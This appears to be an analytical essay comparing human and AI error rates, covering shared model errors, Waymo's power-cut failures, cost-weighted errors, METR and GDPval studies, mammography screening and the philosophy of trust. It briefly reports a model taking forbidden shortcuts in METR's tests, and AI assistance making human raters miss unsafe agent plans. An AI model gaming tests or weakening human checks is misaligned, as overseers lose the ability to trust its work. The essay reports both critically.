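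*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the weakest got 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, or about 48 wrong answers compared with Gemini's 29. On average, 87% of the models that got a given question wrong chose the same wrong option.

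A majority vote of the 15 models beat 11 of them and did much better than their average accuracy of about 75%. It lost to the top four partly because a weak model's vote counted as much as a strong one's. A law firm that had never tested the models wouldn't know which four to pick. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help because models fail together is therefore too strong.

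Shared errors were still expensive. If 15 models with 75% accuracy erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

The researchers also note that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and they take this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is very weak evidence, because each question had four options, and if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

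### Fake photographs

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) measured the errors of people and models on the same set of images. The study collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged parcels and spoiled food. Six image generators each made a matching fake of every photograph. Four models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without special training judged 20 each.

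People were right 65% of the time and made about as many errors on real photographs as on fakes. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed 56% of the fakes on average. The models' results, scored as right or wrong on each image, correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84 and with people's results at 0.26 to 0.34.

All four models missed the same fake in 38.8% of cases, whereas the researchers calculate that this would have happened in 9.9% if the models' errors were independent. Much of the gap arises because some generators make better fakes than others. The models caught almost every image from one generator and only 6% from another. Multiplying the four models' miss rates separately for each generator and then averaging the results predicts that all four would miss about 29% of the fakes. So about two-thirds of the gap comes from differences between generators, and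 the rest comes from the models missing the same individual images.

This distinction is of little help to a court, because a forger can choose the generator, but it matters for the comparison with people. The study doesn't give the correlation between one person and another, and each image had only two or three human judgements on average. With so few judgements, the human data are noisy, which weakens any correlation measured with them. The study is therefore good evidence that the four models share errors, but weaker evidence that people don't.

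### Different answers, same error

Copies of a language model share errors because they all have the same bias, even though they often give different answers to the same question. Their errors differ only in variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a model estimates how long repairs will take. Its average error varies between repairs with a standard deviation of 3 days, and its answers about any one repair vary with a standard deviation of 2 days. The variances are 9 and 4, so the errors of two copies correlate at 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69, even though the copies rarely give the same answer. One copy's typical error is √13, or 3.6 days. Averaging 100 copies removes nearly all the variation between attempts but not the error the copies share on each repair, so the typical error falls only to about 3 days.

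The study of rough numerical estimates shows this pattern in 15 small models. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between attempts (from −0.01 to +0.03). But different models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme questions.

Suppose a thousand offices each use a copy of the same AI system to read a form, and one day the form has a new layout that each copy has a 60% chance of misreading. About 600 offices fail. If the same layout came back a week later, about 600 would fail again, though many would be different offices. An engineer who studied one office would see what looked like an occasional random fault, and would have to look at all the offices on the same day to see the cause.

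People who want to catch a model's errors often ask it the same question several times and trust an answer that keeps coming back. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how well this works when a model reasons before it answers. The main comparison used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning. This meant that nothing else about the model changed. Each model answered every problem in five sets eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical:

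sum of a(a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *a* is the number of times each particular wrong answer appears. If six of eight answers are wrong, and four of these are "12" and two are "15", the result is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 0.47.

Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems on which both versions had made at least two errors, so the easier problems that reasoning had solved don't explain the result.

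A user who sees the same wrong answer five times out of eight will probably believe it. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, cutting the share of problems on which most attempts failed from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics problems, taking a vote of eight attempts instead of a single answer removed about a quarter of the errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Agreement also remained a useful sign of a right answer. For the smaller Qwen3 on mathematics, right answers had more agreement than wrong ones in about 92% of pairs with reasoning and 95% without it. Althoubi's title therefore overstates the practical loss.

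Althoubi tried weighting the votes by the model's confidence in 280 combinations of methods, models and problem sets, and none was significantly better than a simple majority vote. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the largest commercial models.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm their choice, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars that stopped in the middle of intersections while other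 drivers swerved around them.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, gives the clearest figures. Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or about two per car. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, but people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county transport authority (SFCTA).

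One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way when firefighters arrived at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold.

The cars failed together because they shared a rule about when to ask for help and the remote staff who answered, not because they all misjudged the traffic lights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each of the 829 cars asks for help once an hour, which makes about 14 requests a minute, and the staff keep up. During a power cut, each car asks every ten minutes, which makes 83 requests a minute. After ten minutes, about 630 cars are waiting, and the staff would need half an hour to answer them even if no more requests arrived. A test of one car at one dark traffic light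 would have found nothing wrong, because the staff could have answered its request right away.

Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might have to move particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each request for help as a separate problem.

The power cut caused gridlock among human drivers too, and SFMTA accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded taxis from those of the outage. It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks staff were too busy to report many others. Nobody counted how often human drivers blocked an ambulance. The crash rates described earlier would include almost none of this disruption.

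SFMTA is more worried about larger fleets and larger emergencies, such as an earthquake. Whether the remote staff could cope would depend on how many there are per car, and Waymo declined to disclose that ratio at a city hearing in March 2026.

### Dependence between people

A fair comparison has to account for the errors people share, because they learn from the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and defer to the same senior colleagues. In the false-memory experiments, an extreme case, people who had no contact with one another often "remembered" the same missing word.

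Safety engineers have allowed for this for decades. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear power stations sets out a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. HEART has no way to represent dependence, but THERP has five levels of it. If *p* is the chance of the second error on its own, the analyst replaces it with a higher chance once the first error has happened. For example, suppose an operator sets a valve wrongly 1% of the time, and a colleague who checks the valve misses the error 1% of the time when working independently:

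| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | With *p* = 1% | Both errors happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | p | 1% | 1 time in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

An analyst might choose a higher level of dependence if the two people work side by side, or if a junior checks a senior's work. At high dependence, the check catches only about half the errors.

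When both people have the same chance of error, these formulas are equivalent to correlations of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 and 1, so people and models can be compared on one scale. The two panels of AI judges, at 0.21 and 0.39, fall between moderate (0.14) and high (0.5) dependence. The three forecasting models, at 0.77, fall between high and complete dependence, though the shared uncertainty of the events inflates that figure. Models from different companies may therefore be about as independent as two colleagues on the same shift. However, the handbook's levels are based largely on expert judgement, not measurements of how people behave.

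The larger difference between people and copies of a model is probably how widely their errors are correlated. A tired team in one control room doesn't make teams elsewhere more tired, whereas copies of a model share their weaknesses wherever they run. Some human errors do spread as widely. A mistake in a national dosing guideline, for example, will mislead doctors in every hospital that follows it, so their errors will be correlated much like those of model copies.

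People who consult the same model could also come to share its errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The users' forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but Spiro could explain this by the forecasts and the answers both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters, so the result is weak evidence about people who trust a chatbot more readily.

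Spiro suggests that models have also inherited human biases from their training text. Across five topics, the pattern of users' errors before ChatGPT closely resembled that of the models (a correlation of 0.87), but five topics are too few to establish this. If Spiro is right, people also make some of the errors that models share with one another, and a human check would miss those too.

### One repair for every copy

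Defenders of shared systems point out that a developer can repair every copy at once, while teaching 829 taxi drivers a new rule would take longer, and some would forget it. After the power cut, Waymo said it was updating its whole fleet to take account of regional outages, so that the cars could cross intersections with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

An error shared by copies of a model can be corrected in all of them at once, and this advantage grows with the number of copies. Suppose a thousand offices follow a wrong rule. If the head office writes to a thousand clerks and 90% of them change what they do, 100 offices still make the error. If the offices all use one model, a single successful update corrects them all.

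Someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected. When clerks make different mistakes, their answers will sometimes conflict, and a supervisor can ask why. Copies that share a mistake may all give the same answer, so comparing offices won't reveal it. The supervisor needs outside evidence, such as a customer's complaint or a sample of cases that a person has worked through separately. The failure during the power cut was easy to notice because the cars stood in the road, but a wrong and plausible figure on a thousand forms could go unnoticed for months.

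The repair may also fail everywhere at once, as Waymo's school bus recall seems to have done, at least in part, and an update can introduce a new fault. Installing the update in 50 of the thousand offices first would limit the damage, but it would not protect against an outside event that reaches every copy at once, such as a power cut or a change to the form. For those events the operator needs spare staff or a safe way to stop.

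Waymo could order every car to pull over and then bring them back to its depots in waves, while city officials could only advise residents to stay at home. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm, more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the substation. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, when the service had officially stopped but cars were still standing in the streets.

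## Whether equal accuracy means equal usefulness

Someone choosing between a person and an AI system with the same error rate also needs to know what their errors cost. Expected cost weights each type of error by the damage it does:

expected cost per case = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

where each *p* is the chance of one type of error and each *c* is its average cost.

Suppose a person and an AI each process the same 1,000 insurance claims, and each gets 30 wrong:

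| | Errors costing $100 | Errors costing $50,000 | Total cost | Cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 30 | 0 | $3,000 | $3.00 |
| AI | 29 | 1 | $52,900 | $52.90 |

To do as much damage with $100 errors, the person would have to get 529 of the 1,000 claims wrong.

The error profile can also favour the AI. If the person types two extra zeros into one payment, while the AI makes only $100 errors, the two totals swap places. The insurer would then lose less with the AI even if it made 300 errors, ten times as many as the person, because they would cost only $30,000. Waymo's crash record may be a real example. Its advantage over human drivers seems larger for crashes with serious or fatal injuries than for injury crashes in general, although the confidence intervals overlap.

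Expected cost is much harder to measure than an error rate because it can depend almost entirely on rare errors. If the AI makes a $50,000 error once in 1,000 claims on average, a test of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of including none, and the AI will then seem to cost about as much as the person. By the rule of three, a test with no such errors can't rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would cost $150 a claim. The insurer could therefore know both error rates quite precisely without knowing whether the AI or the person costs less.

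Checking for expensive errors may help more than lowering the error rate. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims lead to payments above $10,000, and a supervisor spends $30 checking each one. If she catches the $50,000 error, the AI's total falls to $3,500. But she would miss a claim the AI wrongly refused that ended in a lawsuit, because there would be no large payment to check.

### How much failure a task can tolerate

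Thomas Kwa's view that some tasks need a success rate above 98% also comes down to cost. Let *s* be the labour that an AI saves on each task and *c* the cost of a failure that nobody notices. Ignoring the errors a person would have made, the AI is worth using only if its failure rate is below s/c. Some invented examples:

| Task | Saving per task | Cost of an unnoticed failure | Highest tolerable failure rate |
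| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling a holiday photo | $0.10 | $0.20 | 50% |
| Approving an invoice | $4 | $200 | 2% |
| Setting a drug dose | $5 | $50,000 | 0.01% |

An AI can have a higher error rate and still be worth using if the person it replaces also makes errors. If a clerk wrongly approves or rejects 1% of invoices, at $200 per error, replacing her saves $2 per invoice in errors. If it also saves $4 per invoice in other costs, the AI can get up to 3% of invoices wrong before it costs more than she does.

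When failures are easy to spot, a much higher error rate is acceptable. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the AI's attempt takes six minutes, trying the AI first saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than 10% of the time. An AI can therefore be useful for some work even if it usually fails, though a 97% success rate is too low for other work.

Fewer failures don't always mean less labour, either. Writing for METR, Kwa expects that an AI which needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways, so each failure will take longer to fix. Five failures that take 40 minutes each to fix require as much work as ten that take 20 minutes each.

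### Passing tests and usable work

Automated software tests can catch code that gives wrong answers, but they generally don't catch code that other programmers would struggle to maintain. A model can therefore have a low error rate on tests but a high one when its code is judged by whether somebody could use it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured both accuracy and usefulness for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Its code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults.

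The agent's failure rate was therefore 62% by one standard and 100% by the other, but neither figure measures how much labour it saved. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 submissions acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took, so a submission that failed the stricter standard could still have been useful. The estimates are rough, and the METR researchers who made them had not written the original solutions. In a separate trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

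A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), put human and AI work through the same review. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, judged 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without being told which were which. The AI changes were solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems, and nearly all had passed its automatic tests. The projects had accepted all the human changes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

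METR divides each model's score by the 68% to allow for inconsistency between reviewers. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points, so a study that didn't include human work would have counted some rejections caused by reviewer inconsistency as model failures.

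METR warns against reading the study as a contest between people and AI. The human changes had already been reviewed and revised, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. However, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

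Two models in the study also had similar scores but differed in usefulness. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude 4 Opus's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But on many problems where the older model would have failed the automatic tests, the newer one wrote working code with poor style. A developer would much rather tidy up working code than find out why a program gives the wrong answer.

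### How bad the failures were

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in grading how bad a model's failures are. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, created tasks from their own work and supplied the finished document, spreadsheet or other product. Other experts in the same occupation compared this with an AI's version, without labels showing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

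The researchers then took a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional, and asked further experts to grade it:

| Grade of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Better than the human version after all | 23% |
| Acceptable, but worse than the human version | About 48% |
| Bad, and unfit for use | About 26% |
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong | About 3% |

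GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so an error rate that counted every loss as a failure would be 61%. But if none of its winning work had serious faults, about 18% of everything it produced was unfit for use, including nearly 2% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

Nobody graded the human work on the same scale. Some of the professionals' versions that lost to GPT-5 may also have been unfit for use, or dangerous. A catastrophic failure rate of 2% would be alarming if the professionals' rate were 0.1%, and reassuring if it were 4%. The professionals in GDPval also had strong records and chose tasks they knew well, so their failure rate is probably lower than a typical employee's. OpenAI could settle much of this by asking the same experts to grade the losing human work.

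Severity is also missing from the paper's estimate of how much time AI saves. It supposes that an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the expert needs without AI. On average, *R* was 109 minutes and *H* was 404. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes, so the expected time is 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert at producing a draft, but using it made her only 1.12 times as fast. The method saves time only if the model wins more than about 27% of comparisons (109/404). GPT-4o won 12.5%, so trying it first would have slowed her down.

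The formula understates the model's usefulness in one respect, because it assumes the expert starts again whenever the model's draft loses, even though about half of GPT-5's losing drafts were acceptable. But it also assumes that she notices every bad draft and that her own version is always good. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the formula also leaves out the time people normally spend reviewing human work and the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

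That last cost could cancel the saving from using AI. By the same method, GPT-5 saves about $54 on a task that would cost $361 without it. If reviewers missed one in ten of its catastrophic failures, and each missed failure cost $30,000, the expected loss would be about $55 a task. A full comparison would also subtract the expected loss from professionals' own catastrophic failures, but no one has counted those.

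The paper also estimates that an expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough would work 1.39 times as fast. This assumes that every draft has the same 39% chance of being good enough. GPT-5 never solved about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, so on some tasks the expert would keep reviewing drafts without getting a usable one. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the formula is too pessimistic about retries, because the expert would improve her instructions each time and get faster at reviewing.

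Some failures were easy to prevent. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't fully follow instructions. A longer prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts removed the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

### People and models that fail on different cases

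When humans and AI err on different cases, each can correct the other. Researchers call the potential gain from combining their judgments complementarity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 3,957 questions of the kind people face when supervising AI, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. At least three of 416 paid online raters answered each question. Their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model.

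| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or the model had it would score 78.0%. On the questions that the researchers held back for testing, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60. Picking this way between a person and a model would have scored 78% to 79%, compared with 75% between the two models.

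The 78% is an upper limit that no real method could reach. As in the test on Colombian law, some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, especially because several of the question sets offered only two choices.

The researchers tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet gave three possible answers, each with a short argument, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Neither changed overall accuracy much, with raters scoring 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

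The raters' answers nevertheless became much less useful as a check. Without help, the raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but with Sonnet's help they were right on only 20.6%. On 1,000 questions, Sonnet would make 347 errors, and the raters would correct about 71 of them instead of 127. They made up most of the loss by being right more often on questions that Sonnet also got right, which doesn't help someone who already has Sonnet's answer. With Gemini's method, the share of Gemini's errors that the raters corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

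The new errors could also be serious. In one set of questions about an agent's plans, unassisted raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. Those with Sonnet's help recognised 81.2%, so they missed nearly twice as many. Accuracy on safe plans rose, but wrongly approving a dangerous plan usually does more harm than wrongly stopping a safe one.

People seem to have relied on the suggestions. On one set of questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its three suggestions was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one, although they couldn't see which was the top answer. In Gemini's version of a quiz on cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so the rater usually only had to approve them.

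These results have three limitations. The researchers collected data for each condition in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The raters were not specialists, and professionals might be less likely to give up a correct answer. Each method used only one model, so another model might have done better with the same method.

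### Choosing whom to believe

The other way to use two sets of answers is to collect them separately and choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing on 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing. Even with only the best rule kept for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the model, whichever was better.

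This is hard because choosing matters only on the 28.2% of questions where exactly one side is right. Sonnet is right on 55% of these, so always believing it already gives 65.3% accuracy across all questions. To gain five points, a method would need to pick correctly on about 73% of that 28.2%, using confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers only moderately well. On the pairwise measure of discrimination described earlier, where 0.5 is chance, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Agreement among the human raters, used as a measure of their confidence, scored 0.64.

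Discrimination can make two equally accurate AIs differ in usefulness. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), people made decisions with advice from several AIs, each right 66% of the time. Participants were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's when the AI had better discrimination. The gain also grew modestly, by about two percentage points for each 0.1 increase in discrimination.

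Better calibration was no substitute. Shi and colleagues found that improving it didn't necessarily improve the models' discrimination.

### What experiments on combinations find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 other experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new.

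Both analyses express results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If people without AI average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means that people with AI average 65.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

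On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 results, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pair beat both the person and the AI when the person was stronger (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54). This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while weaker ones overrule it at the wrong times. The 2026 analysis also found that people gained most from AI when it was better than they were. That is compatible with the pair doing worse than the AI alone, since a weak chess player gains a lot from a computer's advice but would gain more by playing all of its moves.

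*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that pairs in the 2024 analysis did worse on decisions but better on creating content, and that there was no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Comparing the pair with the better of the two is a little unfair to the pair, because researchers identify the better one from the scores, and the higher of two noisy scores is on average too high. If a person and an AI were equally good, and each average score had a standard error of 2 points, the higher average would be about 1.1 points too high. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a *g* of about 0.1, which could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

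The 2026 figure is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the rest did not include the AI working alone. Results differed widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one job. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Relative to the better of the two working alone, pairs of a person and an AI did better in experiments that divided the work, for example by giving each a different part of the task, than in experiments that did not (p = 0.031). The researchers warn that this is only an association, because the experiments may have differed in other ways.

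### Sharing the reading of mammograms

The most impressive evidence for dividing the work comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the arrangement with software reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

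The researchers then waited two years to see which cancers screening had missed, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to find it.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
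| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

The trial had to show that interval cancers were at most 20% more common with AI. They were 12% less common, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI arrangement passed but was not shown to be better on this measure. The last three rows describe how dangerous the missed cancers were, which is closer to an error profile than most trials get. All three favour AI, but the counts are small and the comparisons are only descriptive.

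The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared with AI. Some of the other 65 might have surfaced at a later screening, when they would have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused any harm. Encouragingly, the increase was in invasive cancers, not in those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue. False alarms don't seem to explain the extra detections. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the trial's first 80,033 women, doctors called back 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

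MASAI had no group in which the software read mammograms alone, so it can't show whether a radiologist and the software together did better than the software alone. It compared two ways of organising the work, which is the choice facing a screening service that is short of radiologists. Some evidence suggests that dropping the remaining radiologist would be risky. When researchers ran MASAI's version of the software on past mammograms, it gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight had a lower score. It also gave its top score to 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. A top score only sends a mammogram to a second radiologist, who may miss the cancer as well.

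## Whether equal accuracy means equal trustworthiness

The MASAI figures describe mammograms that radiologists have already read. A screening service that adopts the software has to predict how it will do on future mammograms, perhaps after the scanner, the patients or the software has changed. Managers have the same problem with a new colleague, and they usually try to learn about her character as well as her accuracy. A person and a program with equal error rates may not be equally trustworthy if past performance predicts future performance better for one than for the other.

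### Reliance and trust

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from relying on them. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. For Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will, which gives them a chance to do harm that you are confident they won't take. A shopper who no longer trusts strangers not to poison the food on the shelves can still rely on their fear of the security guards.

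Baier wrote that people who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers have mostly ignored being let down and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. The distinction matters here because most errors let people down without betraying them, as when a pharmacist miscounts a patient's tablets.

On accounts like Baier's, nobody can trust an AI system, because it has no good will towards anyone. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws this conclusion about medicine. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, accepts that people can have confidence in an AI, think it competent and be vulnerable to its actions, but argues that it can't betray them or act from the right motives. He was criticising a European Commission expert group's call for "trustworthy AI". His main worry is that the phrase moves responsibility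 from companies to their products. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", according to *Keep Trusting*.

Other philosophers use the word "trust" more broadly. *Caveat usor* (2023) treats one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude. A person who trusts in this sense has stopped asking whether something is doing its job, and can take that attitude to a program as easily as to a colleague. Robertson argues in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) that a sound track record can make it appropriate to trust an AI even if nobody can explain how it works.

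Part of this dispute is only about the word "trust". A hospital that says "rely on" instead still has to decide how much the program may do unsupervised. The substantive question is whether knowing a person's motives lets us make predictions that a track record alone does not.

### What a good record shows

Suppose a pharmacist, Grace, and a program have each made 20 errors in dispensing 20,000 prescriptions. Grace's manager will infer from her record that she is careful, and will expect her to be careful with a new drug too. The manager will also expect her to ask for help when a case is beyond her knowledge, and to phone the doctor if a dose is correct for the patient's recorded weight but the patient looks half that weight. Grace could lose her licence for negligence, so she has a reason to stay careful.

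Each of these inferences extends Grace's record to cases it doesn't include. The program's 20 errors don't support such inferences in the same way. The program might handle the new drug perfectly, but the evidence on brittleness and on models' confidence ratings gives the manager no reason to assume it will.

Judgments of character are less reliable than they feel, though. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, reported steady returns to his investors for decades while running an enormous fraud. Good character also doesn't prevent slips, and the people in the sleep experiment judged their own impairment poorly.

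A program's record can also contain evidence about how it will behave elsewhere. An employer who caught a job applicant copying the answers wouldn't treat this as just one failed question. It is reasonable to react the same way to GPT-5.6 Sol's forbidden shortcuts in METR's tests, whether or not the model has anything like motives, because a model that takes shortcuts in a test may also take them in real work.

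Motives matter less when somebody checks the results. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) describes a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. His clients can rely on him without trusting him, and someone who only wants a correct tax return loses little from the lack of trust.

### Parachutes that nearly fail

Pritchard nevertheless argues that generative AI doesn't deserve even the kind of trust people place in objects. He accepts that it is reliable, in that it is usually right, but says trust also requires safety, meaning that the outcome could not easily have been different. His example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump. He thinks generative AI is similar because it fabricates so readily, and because it usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user objects, which he takes as a sign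 of indifference to the truth. He concludes that users can't acquire knowledge simply by believing it, though they can still learn from it if they check its answers.

For a single jump, however, two parachutes that each fail once in 100 times are equally dangerous, even if only one of them nearly fails the other 99 times. The near-failures matter because a parachute that barely opens in mild weather may fail more often in the cold, so the jumper has less reason to expect its 99% success rate to last.

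Pritchard says that jumpers carry a reserve parachute to make failure less easy, not because the main one is unreliable. But if each parachute fails once in 100 times, independently, the chance of both failing is 1 in 10,000, so the ordinary failure rate is enough to explain why jumpers carry a reserve. His standard would also rule out many human sources. Medical papers misreport the sources they cite about 17% of the time, so a reader who simply believes them could easily be wrong.

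### The cost of waiting for better machines

The case against a stricter standard for machines is that keeping a self-driving car off the road leads to more deaths if the car is slightly safer than the person it replaces. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated the number of extra deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

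Their model calculates road deaths year by year with and without self-driving cars. According to Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user chooses how fast the cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, how they affect the amount people drive, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded. If the amount of driving stays the same, the number of lives saved in a year is roughly

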